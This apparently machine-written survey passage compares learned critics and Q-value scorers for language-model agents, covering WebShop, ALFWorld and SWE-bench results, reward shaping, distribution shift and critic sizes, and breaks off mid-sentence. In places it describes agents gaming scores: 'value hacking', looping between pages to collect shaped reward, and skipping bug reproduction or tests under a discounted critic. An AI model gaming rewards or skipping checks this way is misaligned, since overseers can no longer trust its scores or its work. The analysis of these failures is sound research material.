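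A small language model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. The score is the change in log-probability from the model's original version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to its trained version, $\pi_\theta$:

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$$

Suppose training raises this model's probability of clicking A from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers B's from 0.6 to 0.3. With $\beta=1$, A scores $\log(0.7/0.4)=0.56$ and B scores $\log(0.3/0.6)=-0.69$. The method needs no value head, but it needs the model from both before and after training. Training constrains only the difference between the scores of two actions in the same situation, so the scores can rank candidates on a page, but they don't estimate the probability of success.

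The scorer was Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. All its training pairs came from attempts by Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter agent. With five candidates per turn, the same scorer improved every agent that Zhai and colleagues tried:

| Average reward | WebShop, agent alone | WebShop, with Q | HotpotQA, agent alone | HotpotQA, with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
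| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

For Phi-3-mini, the scorer also did better than making five complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest true reward. That method scored 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotpotQA. Each test set had 100 tasks, so the HotpotQA gains of 0.04 and 0.06 amount to four and six questions.

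Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on the other agents to unfamiliar states and actions. The stronger agents also had less room to improve, and on WebShop all four finished between 0.60 and 0.64, which could equally reflect a limit in the scorer. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.46 with a scorer trained on its own attempts and 0.44 with the one trained on Phi-3-mini's, so the mismatch made little difference, at least for that pair of agents.

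Adding more candidate actions raised Phi-3-mini's WebShop reward, but by less each time. The reward was 0.30 with one candidate, 0.50 with three, 0.61 with five and 0.63 with seven. When the training pairs compared whole attempts instead of single steps, the reward with five candidates was only 0.50.

### Software environments that cannot be restored

Tree search at run time requires returning to earlier states, which Docker containers do not reliably allow. Zainullina and colleagues (May 2025) therefore tested two methods that only move forward:

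- In one-step lookahead, the critic scores four possible next actions and the agent executes the best.
- In trajectory selection, the agent makes several complete attempts in fresh containers, and the critic picks one by the score of its last action.

Trajectory selection resembles the last stage of QLASS's algorithm, but it uses the critic to choose a trajectory, without access to the true reward. A deployed agent can therefore use it, since a developer can compare several proposed code changes before accepting one.

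The agents had to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. One agent was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, and the critic was a separate model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives success rates on 50 randomly chosen issues:

| Method | Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead, 4 candidates | 26.8% | 27.2% |
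| Selection from 5 attempts | 27.2% | 34.0% |
| Both, with 5 attempts | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Both, with 10 attempts | 41.7% | Not tested |

For the Qwen agent, lookahead in a single attempt did about as well as selecting from five complete attempts. The two methods also work well together, reaching 40.8% on all 500 issues with eight candidates per turn and 15 attempts. That result includes a simpler aid, which restarts the agent whenever it crashes or runs out of context before submitting an answer. Restarting alone, without a critic, raised the Qwen agent's score from 16.2% to 22.8% on the smaller set, so it belongs among the baselines.

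The critic's training data included attempts by several versions of the Qwen agent but none by GPT-4o, and its prompt named the version it was scoring. Lookahead still added 5.2 points to GPT-4o's success rate, about half the gain for the Qwen agent. In GPT-4o's successful attempts, the critic's scores stayed flat through the middle, which suggests that it did not detect useful intermediate steps by an agent missing from its training data. Trajectory selection, which uses only the score at the end of each attempt, added 12 points.

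The discount factor $\gamma$ also affects which actions score highest. When Zainullina and colleagues trained critics with $\gamma$ closer to 1, the agent's attempts became longer and succeeded more often. A strongly discounted critic gives a higher score to an action that ends the task sooner, so the agent can skip reproducing the bug or running the tests.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

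Every score contains some error, and picking the maximum favours candidates whose errors are positive. Suppose that all the candidates are equally good and that their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $s$. With two candidates, the winner's score is too high by $s/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $0.56s$. The bias grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Average overrating of the winner | If $s=0.10$ |
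|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56s$ | 0.06 |
| 4 | $1.03s$ | 0.10 |
| 8 | $1.42s$ | 0.14 |
| 16 | $1.77s$ | 0.18 |

If eight actions are each worth 0.50 and $s$ is 0.10, the top score will be about 0.64. This overestimate doesn't hurt task performance, because all eight actions are equally good, but it makes the score misleading as a forecast. To get a more accurate forecast, a builder can choose the action with one estimator and take its value from another, as in double Q-learning.

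Choosing the highest-scored action harms task performance when the scores are less accurate for bad actions than for good ones. Suppose a familiar command is worth 0.60 and the head scores it exactly, while unusual commands are worth 0.40 and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. With one unusual command among the candidates, the agent picks it over the familiar one 16% of the time. With seven, it picks an unusual command 70% of the time, since only one has to be overrated enough. The expected value of the chosen action falls from 0.57 to 0.46, so sampling more candidates makes the agent worse.

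Zainullina and colleagues saw signs of this in their software agent. The benefit of lookahead levelled off at eight candidates. Lookahead also raised the average score of attempts that went on to fail, an effect they call "value hacking". Some of that rise is harmless, because always executing the highest-scoring candidate raises the average score.

Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, a follow-up from the same team, describes the problem as one of adversarial examples, because a wider search is more likely to find attempts that the critic scores wrongly. Retraining the critic on the attempts that the search finds should help, but each round is slow and expensive.

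Nebius tried a 32-billion-parameter critic that reasons in writing before it labels an attempt good or bad. The first round of reinforcement learning failed because most of the training attempts were failures, so the critic learned to answer "bad" every time. After balancing the data and penalising false acceptances more heavily, Nebius obtained one critic with a better trade-off between missed successes and false acceptances than the original. Because this critic judges only complete attempts, it can replace the Q-value in trajectory selection but not in one-step lookahead. It also needs ten runs per attempt to produce a usable score.

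Builders can test for improvement directly by measuring task success on held-out tasks with 2, 4 and 8 candidates, because a rising average score is not evidence of it.

### Paying for value or for changes in value

To train the agent, the builder has to turn the scores into rewards. If the builder gives the agent a reward of $V$ at every turn, the agent gains by staying in a promising situation as well as by reaching one. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and two pages in the shoe shop each have a value of 0.75. An agent that clicks back and forth between them gets 0.75 a turn for doing nothing useful. If the reward is the change in value, $V(s')-V(s)$, the agent gets zero for each of those clicks.

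The table compares the total rewards of the buyer and the wanderer, starting from the results page, which has a value of 0.45. The buyer clicks A, chooses a colour and makes the right purchase, passing through pages worth 0.75 and 0.90. The wanderer goes to a page worth 0.75 and moves between pages of that value until it reaches the limit of 15 turns.

| Reward added to the final outcome | Buyer | Wanderer |
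|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| $V$ of each page reached | 2.65 | 11.25 |
| Change in $V$ | 0.55 | −0.45 |

Rewarding the agent with $V$ at every turn gives it four times as much reward for wandering as for buying the shoes. Rewarding it with $Q$ at every turn has the same problem. Choudhury's AgentPRM avoids this by using $Q$ to compare responses to the same situation, instead of adding up Q-values over an episode.

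When the extra reward at each step is the change in value, the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Every attempt's total is its outcome minus the value of the starting page, so the buyer gets 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and the wanderer gets 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. Complete attempts therefore rank the same as they would without the extra reward. This holds only if the value after the episode ends is set to zero, including when the agent runs out of turns. Otherwise, the wanderer would avoid the final deduction of 0.75 and keep the 0.30 it gained by reaching the first page.

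With discounting, the reward should change to $\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, using the same $\gamma$ as the agent's training. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the reward is still the plain difference $V(s')-V(s)$, the agent can gain by looping between pages. Going from the results page to A's page gives a reward of 0.30, and going back a turn later gives −0.30, which is discounted to −0.27. The agent gains 0.03 from each loop. Under the correct formula, it loses about 0.09.

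Adding the environment's reward to the step score $\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ gives the temporal-difference residual used in generalized advantage estimation (GAE). At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate values cancel when GAE sums the residuals, so the step scores change what the agent learns only when $\lambda$ is below 1. Lowering $\lambda$ also increases the effect of the critic's errors.

### Distribution shift

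A scorer is reliable only near the situations and actions in its training data. Distribution shift occurs when the agent moves away from them, and using the scores can cause it. Suppose the shoe shop's results page has an advertisement that isn't in the head's training data. Clicking on it leads to the right purchase only 10% of the time, but the head scores the click at 0.85.

If the head mistakenly scores clicking on an advertisement above every other action, an agent that samples one action at a time and clicks on the advertisement 2% of the time loses little. If the agent instead samples eight candidates and always takes the one with the highest score, it will click on the advertisement on about 15% of visits, because only one of the eight has to be that click. If it trains on the head's scores, it may learn to click on the advertisement every time. New attempts would reveal the mistake,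 but only if the builder adds them to the head's training data before the agent has learned the habit.

### How Q-Evolve works

Q-Evolve, the method of Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization*, tries to prevent this by scoring only actions that are in the critic's training data. The agent first learns to imitate expert demonstrations. It then goes through rounds of four stages:

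1. **Mixed data.** The agent makes its own attempts at the tasks, and these join the expert demonstrations in a fixed dataset. Simple rules add penalties of 0.3 for a badly formatted response, 0.2 for an invalid action and 0.1 for an action that changes nothing.
2. **Critic.** V and Q learn from this dataset by a weighted form of implicit Q-learning, which never needs the value of an unrecorded action.
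3. **Process rewards.** GAE turns the critic's values and the final outcomes into an advantage for every recorded step.
4. **Agent.** The agent trains on the same recorded steps, becoming more likely to repeat those with positive advantages and less likely to repeat the others.

The improved agent then collects new attempts for the next round. The environment only has to restart tasks, so the method does not need to build trees or return to intermediate states.

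The critic learns from both demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. A weak agent rarely succeeds, so its attempts alone would give the critic few rewards to learn from. The demonstrations add successes, but they contain few of the mistakes that the agent makes.

The weights in the second stage favour later steps and successful attempts. Papernotes' *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization*, a summary of the paper, gives the weight of step $t$ in an attempt of $T$ steps as

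$$w_t=0.5+0.5\left(\frac{t}{T}+d\right)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the attempt ended with a reward and 0 if it did not. Halfway through an attempt, a success has a weight of 1.25 and a failure 0.75. This makes the critic optimistic. If a head learned directly from outcomes with these weights, the click on A would get a value of 0.83 instead of 0.75, and the click on B 0.36 instead of 0.25. Ordinary implicit Q-learning is optimistic about the agent's choices but not about luck in the environment. Weights that depend on the outcome favour lucky results too, so the method may suit predictable environments like ALFWorld better than random ones.

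The penalties from the first stage help train the critic, but the reward term in GAE contains only the environment's reward. According to Papernotes, this worked better than either adding the penalties to the advantages or using no penalties.

The last stage uses PPO's clipped objective with two different limits:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_t\big),\qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}}>\epsilon_{\text{high}}$$

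As before, $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the limits are 0.4 for decreases and 0.2 for increases. The limit on raising the probability of clicking A is then the same as in ordinary PPO. Lowering the probability of B improves the objective until that probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.36, whereas in ordinary PPO the improvement would stop at 0.48. The agent can thus move away from bad actions faster than it moves towards good ones. A further penalty keeps the agent close to a reference model.

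Implicit Q-learning is usually paired with a different rule, advantage-weighted regression, in which the agent imitates every recorded action, weighted by the exponential of its advantage. The click on A gets a weight of 1.35 and the click on B a weight of 0.82. If the dataset contains both clicks from the same page, the agent still shifts towards A. But most recorded histories are followed by only one action, and where that action is a click on B, the agent learns to imitate it.

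### Q-Evolve's results and sample cost

The project page, *Q-Evolve* (2026), compares the method with QLASS on the same Llama-2-7B base model:

| Average reward × 100 | Starting agent | QLASS | Q-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 53.0 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 60.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 |
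| ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 67.2 | 82.8 | 89.6 |

The results are nearly equal on WebShop. In ALFWorld, Q-Evolve solved 18 more of the 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 9 more of the 134 in unfamiliar ones. It also needs no critic or extra candidates after training.

Q-Evolve took about 20,000 environment steps in ALFWorld, compared with 600,000 for QLASS. These counts exclude the expert demonstrations, since the project page lists plain fine-tuning at zero steps. The 3,321 demonstrations have about ten turns each, which adds about 33,500 steps, more than Q-Evolve's agent collected itself. QLASS also uses demonstrations, so the comparison is fair, but the thirtyfold saving does not carry over to tasks without them.

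In ALFWorld, one round of Q-Evolve with Qwen2.5-7B used 13,000 steps and reached 88.6% in familiar rooms and 87.3% in unfamiliar ones. PPO, starting from the same kind of fine-tuned agent, used 320,000 steps and reached 72.6% and 77.6%. This PPO baseline may be weak, because VETTA, the online method of Chen and colleagues, exceeds 90%.

### The same critic as a reranker

One of Q-Evolve's ablations bears directly on whether to use a critic for choosing actions or for training. It keeps the critic, skips the agent's training, and lets the critic choose among the starting agent's candidate actions. Papernotes reports these ALFWorld results after one round:

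| Version | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Critic only reranks actions | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| Training by advantage-weighted regression | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| Training without GAE | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| Training without the critic's weights | 83.6% | 76.1% |
| Training without the rule-based penalties | 83.6% | 82.7% |
| Full method | 87.9% | 86.6% |

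With reranking, the agent solved 161 of the 274 tasks, 13 fewer than the starting agent. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the result is weak evidence that reranking did harm. There is much stronger evidence that reranking failed to help, because an agent trained with the same critic solved 239.

Papernotes attributes training's advantage over reranking to distribution shift. When the critic is used for reranking, the agent proposes actions that the critic has never seen, and the chosen actions lead to unfamiliar situations where its scores are unreliable. The ablation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift, because the two uses also give the agent different information. A reranker has only the critic's predictions, whereas GAE combines them with the recorded outcome of each attempt, so training can correct some of the critic's errors.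 When Zhang and colleagues removed GAE, about half of the advantage over reranking disappeared, even though the agent still trained only on recorded actions.

The critic may also be poor at comparing actions in any situation, familiar or not, because its data mostly contains one action per history.

QLASS shows that reranking can work from the same starting scores of 60.0 and 67.2. It trained its estimator on trees in which several actions branch from one situation, and on thirty times as many environment steps. It also chose between only two candidates, which limits the risk of picking an overrated action. Zhai and colleagues also trained on alternatives from the same situation, and their scorer helped agents whose attempts it had never seen. The software critic also helped one such agent, GPT-4o, though less than it helped its own agent. Scores are therefore less useful for unfamiliar actions,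 but they can still help.

A builder can find out which problem a critic has by running the ranking test both in situations from the critic's training data and in situations the agent reached under the critic's guidance. If accuracy is good in the first set and poor in the second, the critic needs training data from new attempts by the guided agent. If accuracy is near 50% in both, the critic needs training data with several actions from the same situation.

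## Choosing the size of the value model

A separate critic can be as large as the agent or many times smaller. The memory and computing time it needs rise roughly in proportion to its size. Published results differ on how much a larger critic helps. A 70-billion-parameter critic guided a software agent better than an 8-billion-parameter one, but in a simulated household and a simulated shop, an agent trained with a critic of 2 transformer blocks did better than one trained with a critic of 28.

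### Software critics from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Zainullina and colleagues repeated their one-step lookahead test, with the same Qwen agent and the same 50 issues, using critics trained from four base models:

| Critic's base model | Issues fixed | Standard error | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.8% | 1.1 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.8% | 1.1 | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% | 1.2 | 45% |
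| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.2% | 1.1 | 38% |
| No critic | 16.2% | 1.1 | |

Each success rate is an average over ten runs on the same 50 issues. The 5.8-point gap between the two Llama critics is 29 extra successes in 500 attempts, or 3.7 standard errors, so random variation in the agent's sampling is unlikely to explain it. But the gap might change with a different set of issues or if each critic were trained again. The ten runs appear to reuse one trained critic per row, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

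Unequal tuning is a bigger problem. Zainullina and colleagues searched for good learning rates, batch sizes and training schedules only for Llama 3.1 70B, then used the same settings for the other critics. The comparison between the two Llama critics therefore favours the larger one. Neither Qwen critic was tuned separately, and the larger one leads by only 2.6 points, or 1.7 standard errors. The two largest critics are almost the same size but score 4.0 points apart, so the model family or the tuning mattered at least as much as a tenfold difference in size.

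The small critics also improved the agent a lot relative to the computation they added. A critic has to read the same history as the agent, so a 70B critic roughly doubles the computation spent on reading, while an 8B critic adds about 11%. With the 8B critic, the agent still got 45% of the largest gain.

### Larger scorers in CriticSearch

In CriticSearch, Zhang and colleagues do not train the scorer at all. Part of the agent's reward comes from a frozen language model's marks for each search. Two agents trained with no scorer, with a scorer of their own size, and with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

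| Agent | Scorer | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 38.1 | 39.0 | 14.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| 3B | 3B | 41.4 | 40.9 | 18.0 | 36.8 | 34.3 |
| 3B | 30B | 41.9 | 42.4 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 36.5 |
| 7B | None | 41.8 | 40.0 | 18.7 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| 7B | 7B | 44.2 | 42.8 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
| 7B | 30B | 46.1 | 43.2 | 20.5 | 40.8 | 37.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the larger scorer gives higher average performance. The 3B agent's average did rise, but the 7B agent's fell. The difference comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. With the larger scorer, the 3B agent answered eight more of them correctly and the 7B agent answered eight fewer. On the other three datasets, the larger scorer did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 1.0 point. Using a scorer of the agent's own size instead of none added 2.5 points on the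 same datasets.

Even that single point may not be due to size. The 30B model belongs to a newer generation than the smaller scorers, and it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Also, when training collapsed, Zhang and colleagues report the last checkpoint before the collapse, so the agents in the table may not all have trained for the same number of steps.

### VETTA's two-block critic

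Chen and colleagues made smaller critics by cutting down the model from which the agent started. They kept its token embeddings (the table that turns each token into a vector), its first few transformer blocks and its final normalisation layer, and put VETTA's two value heads on top. All the remaining parts stayed trainable. They compared 2, 8 and all 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Environment | Critic blocks | Predicting values | Updating the critic | Critic's share of a training step |
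|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2 | 3.1 s | 16.5 s | 3.8% |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 10.6 s | 50.5 s | 9.8% |
| ALFWorld | 28 | 26.7 s | 125.5 s | 25.6% |
| WebShop | 2 | 1.5 s | 6.5 s | 4.3% |
| WebShop | 8 | 4.3 s | 18.2 s | 9.7% |
| WebShop | 28 | 17.6 s | 74.5 s | 27.8% |

Shrinking the critic from 28 blocks to 2 cut its compute time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. The full critic took up about a quarter of the time for each step, so the whole step would become 22% to 25% shorter. The WebShop figure is less certain because the two runs used different machines.

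The two-block critic also produced the agent with the highest average success in both environments. That agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points in each environment, measured by running the trained agent with three random seeds. This doesn't include variation between training runs, because each critic depth had only one, so a repeat could put the 28-block critic ahead. The results are good evidence that a very shallow critic can work here, but weak evidence that it is better than a deep one.

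Two blocks are a larger share of the model than they sound, because the embeddings stay. On Qwen2.5-7B, the embeddings have 545 million parameters, and each block has about 233 million. A two-block critic therefore has

$$545+2\times 233\approx 1{,}011\ \text{million parameters,}$$

of which 54% are embeddings. Training it takes about 16 GB before activations, compared with 122 GB for a critic with as many parameters as the agent. Freezing the embeddings would reduce this to about 8.5 GB. Zainullina and colleagues froze them in their critics, though Chen and colleagues did not. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, so the two-block critic needs only about 7% of the full critic's computation per token.

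The same calculation gives about 330 million parameters for the two-block critic in the depth test. Chen and colleagues also used two blocks with their 7B agent, which reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, but they report the depth comparison only for the 1.5B agent.

### HiPER's smaller critics

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, reduced the critic by choosing a smaller model from the same family. Their agent writes a short subgoal, such as "find a knife", and decides at each turn whether to keep it or switch to another. The critic has one value head for choosing subgoals and another for choosing actions under the current subgoal. The table gives ALFWorld success over three seeds, with the spread that Peng and colleagues report:

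| Agent | Critic | All tasks | Tasks with two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 97.4% ± 1.6 | 95.5% ± 4.4 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 96.1% ± 1.1 | 88.9% ± 7.9 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 95.3% ± 1.4 | 91.3% ± 9.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 87.5% ± 0.6 | 39.3% ± 5.1 |

Using a critic about one-fifth the size of the 7B agent lowered performance by 1.3 points, which is within the spread. The drop was 7.8 points, well outside the spread, when the 1.5B agent had a critic one-third of its size. Most of that loss came from tasks that require the agent to find two objects and put both away. On the simplest tasks, which involve moving one object, the loss was only 1.5 points.

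A critic with fewer than half a billion parameters can work on ALFWorld. VETTA's critic for the 1.5B agent had about 330 million, and that agent succeeded on 95.8% of the two-object tasks, so something other than the parameter count must explain the difference.

The training targets are one possible cause. HiPER's critic learns from one-step targets, the reward plus the critic's own value for the next decision. A success therefore affects the values of earlier decisions only through a chain of predictions, and a weak critic can add error at each step. The chain is likely to be longest in the two-object tasks. VETTA's turn-level targets use $\lambda=0.95$, so the outcome reaches the early turns directly. Another possible cause is that VETTA's critic keeps the embeddings and first blocks of the agent's starting model, whose hidden states have 1,536 dimensions, compared with 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.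 Neither paper tests these explanations.

### AsyPPO: small critics for mathematics

On single-turn mathematics, larger critics kept helping across the range tested. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 agents with smaller Qwen3 critics in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO). A 0.6B critic improved an 8B agent, but by less than a full-size critic did.

Adding a second 0.6B critic and averaging the two predictions barely helped, because both critics had started from the same weights and learned from the same data, so they made nearly the same mistakes. When each critic's error has a standard deviation of 0.20, averaging reduces it to 0.14 if the errors are independent but leaves it at 0.20 if they are identical.

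The solution was to train each critic on a different share of the attempts at every problem. The critics' predictions became more varied, and the agent improved much more. Adding a third or fourth critic produced no comparable gain.

A single 1.7B critic failed to guide the training of a 14B agent, but a single 4B critic succeeded. Two 1.7B critics trained with AsyPPO's method also succeeded, despite having fewer parameters in total than the 4B critic. Two 4B critics gave the best results. Compared with PPO using a full-size critic, AsyPPO reduced peak memory by about 20% and shortened each training step by about 20 seconds.

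Liu and colleagues tried AsyPPO with four critic sizes for the 8B agent, and the agent's best score rose with each increase in critic size. They recommend the largest critic that fits in memory. But the settings they list use one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance.

AsyPPO scores about three points higher than ordinary PPO on the 8B and 14B agents, but this lead should not be credited to the pair of critics alone. The method also leaves out the advantages of the 20% of tokens on which the two critics agree most. In one test with a 4B agent and heavy reuse of data, that change alone added about six points.

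These results do not support a fixed ratio of critic size to agent size. Critics roughly one-fifth the size of the agent worked in both VETTA and HiPER, but a critic one-third the agent's size did not work well in HiPER. In mathematics, a critic one-thirteenth the agent's size helped somewhat, while one at one-eighth failed with a larger agent and harder problems.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

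| Study | Use of the scores | Scorer retrained as the agent changes | Tasks | Effect of a larger scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software critics | Choosing actions | No | Real software issues | Clear gain, partly from tuning |
| CriticSearch | Rewarding searches | No | Questions that need several searches | About one point on three datasets |
| VETTA | Training with GAE | Yes | Household and shopping simulations | No gain |
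| HiPER | Training with GAE | Yes | Household simulation | Large gain up to 1.5B, little after that |
| AsyPPO | Training with GAE | Yes | Mathematics | Steady gain |

A critic used to choose actions has to tell them apart, but a critic used in training can help even if it can't do this. Suppose a small critic gives every page in the shoe shop a value of 0.45. It is useless for choosing between A and B, but in training with $\lambda=1$, 0.45 is exactly the right baseline for the results page, so the average advantages are correct.

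The training signal weakens as $\lambda$ falls, because GAE then relies more on differences between pages:

| $\lambda$ | Average advantage of A | Average advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 0.95 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are for a three-action episode without discounting. In a ten-turn episode, $\lambda=0.95$ would preserve 63% of the first action's signal. VETTA's turn-level advantages and HiPER both use $\lambda=0.95$, so a crude critic could still be adequate for them.

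This difference in use probably explains part of the disagreement, but it cannot explain the AsyPPO results. Larger critics still helped there, even though the listed settings for the 4B and 8B agents use $\lambda=1$, where the critic is only a baseline. A better baseline removes more noise from each update, which can help even when the average update is correct.

A frozen critic is more exposed to distribution shift than one that keeps learning alongside the agent. A larger model may generalise better to unfamiliar situations, which would fit the software result. But HiPER and AsyPPO both retrain their critics throughout, and both still found that some were too small, so regular retraining does not make size irrelevant.

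**Open or narrow tasks.** ALFWorld has six kinds of task and a small set of commands. HiPER's ordinary prompt for it contains much of what a critic needs, including the number of steps taken, the agent's recent observations and actions, and the available actions, all within 2,048 tokens. The software critics had to judge changes to unfamiliar programs from histories of up to 32,768 tokens. A shallow critic has few layers for combining an error message with a line of code that the agent read twenty turns earlier.

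This explanation fits the most evidence. Size helped in software and mathematics, where the critic has to understand the problem, and mattered less in the simulations once the critic was adequate. ScienceWorld, with 30 types of task, is an intermediate case. VETTA, with 2 critic blocks, slightly outperformed Turn-PPO, with 28, there. The methods differ in other ways, but the shallow critic was at least not a serious handicap. None of these studies tests a two-block critic on software, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of how the critic is used.

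**Tuning and data.** The Llama 3.1 70B critic had favourable settings and was trained on a pool of 80,000 attempts. When Zainullina and colleagues cut this data in stages to a quarter of its size, the agent's success tended to fall. They suspect that the shorter runs ended before the critic's bootstrapped targets had stabilised, so part of the drop may be due to shorter training.

VETTA's critic was trained on about 19,200 attempts over 150 updates, with very few available for the first updates. A 28-block critic might need more data before its extra capacity helps, so a builder with a few thousand attempts can't assume that the result from 80,000 will hold. A longer VETTA run with several critic depths would test this, especially if each depth had its own learning rate.

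POISE's tiny probe reads hidden states that the much larger agent has already computed, so its success is not evidence that a small separate model can compute useful representations of the task on its own.

### Better scores or better agents

Most of these experiments measure the agent's success, not the accuracy of the critic's scores, and a more accurate critic does not always train a better agent. VETTA's two-block critic may have predicted outcomes less accurately than the deep one and still trained a better agent. In mathematics, critics with access to the right answers made much better predictions, but the agents they trained were hardly any better.

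A small improvement in ranking is also hard to see in the success rate. Suppose the agent in the shoe shop samples two clicks and lets the critic choose. The clicks are the same in 52% of cases, so the critic matters in only 48%. If it ranks A above B with probability $p$, the chance of the right purchase is

$$0.33+0.24\,p.$$

Increasing ranking accuracy from 60% to 70% would raise the success rate from 47.4% to 49.8%. This 2.4-point gain is about the same size as the gap between the two Qwen critics in the software test, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance in ten runs. Repeated choices in a longer episode can make the effect larger, but a success rate measured on a few dozen tasks will still fail to reveal many real differences between critics.

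CriticSearch is one of the few papers to compare scorers by both their agreement with human labels and how much they improve the agents. In a small test, its 30B scorer agreed with people more often than its 7B scorer did, but it improved the agents by only about a point on the three larger datasets.

AgentProcessBench shows that a larger model is not automatically a better judge of an agent's steps. While building the benchmark, Fan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to generate reference labels, which matched the final human labels 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. The best open model tested on the benchmark did about as well, using only about 3 billion parameters per token. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, from Google's lighter line of models, did much better. The companies do not publish the sizes of all these models, and the instructions for the reference labels may have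 differed from those in the benchmark. Even so, a builder who picks a prompted scorer by size alone could easily choose a worse one.

### Running a size test

A builder can compare critic sizes without training an agent for each one. The reference Q-values in a ranking test depend on the agent and the environment, not on the critic, so the builder can run the continuations, the most compute-intensive part of the test, once and reuse them for every size.

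For a fair comparison, all the critics should learn from the same recorded attempts. Each size needs its own search over learning rates, even if it covers only three or four values. Training the smallest critic twice with different seeds shows how much results can differ by chance. If the larger critic's results are better by no more than that difference, the smaller one is the sensible choice.

A critic used to train an agent has to keep up as the agent changes, so testing it on one fixed agent is not enough. The builder can save attempts from early, middle and late in a pilot run, then train a critic of each size on them in that order. Explained variance on the next batch shows how well each size adapts. A small critic may fall behind when the agent starts to solve longer tasks, as HiPER's 0.5B critic might have done on the two-object tasks.

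### A starting size for each use

The following starting points go beyond the experiments in places, and the last column says where:

| Use | Starting size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions in software or similarly open tasks | The largest critic the budget allows, up to the agent's size, with a 7B or 8B critic for comparison | One software study; the extension to other open tasks is an inference |
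| Training an agent in a narrow simulation | The first two blocks of the agent's starting model, or a 1.5B critic for a 7B agent | Direct tests in ALFWorld, and in WebShop for the two-block critic |
| Training an agent on software, terminal or live web tasks | A quarter to half of the agent's size | Inference from mathematics, where a 4B critic worked for a 14B agent |
| Marking the steps of finished attempts with a prompt | A recent model that agrees well with a sample of human labels | CriticSearch and AgentProcessBench; neither isolates size |

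If a small critic does poorly in training, there are alternatives to making it larger. Raising $\lambda$ in its targets gives it more direct information about outcomes and uses no extra memory. If there are several attempts per task, a second small critic can be trained on different attempts at the same tasks. Both options take fewer resources to try than a critic as large as the agent.

The agents in these comparisons range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the trained critics from about 330 million to 72 billion. The upper end comes entirely from the software study, which used the critic only to choose actions. Where critics were used in training, the largest agents compared had 14 billion parameters in mathematics and 7 billion in multi-turn tasks. T1, the 122-billion-parameter terminal agent, was trained with a critic of its own size, which shows that a critic that large can work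 but not that the agent needed one that large.

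## Deciding whether a learned critic is worth its cost

A critic takes memory, compute and tuning, whereas GRPO gets its baseline by averaging the rewards from several attempts at the same task. Most comparisons of the two use a single batch size, which is the number of attempts used for each update of the agent. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, from November 2026, varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO, which uses a critic, generally did better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew.

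### Why batch size matters

An update can point in the wrong direction because a small batch of attempts is noisy, or because the critic's errors bias the average update. Using more attempts per update reduces the noise but not the bias.

The paper compares each update with the true policy gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the agent raises its expected reward fastest. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected similarity is roughly

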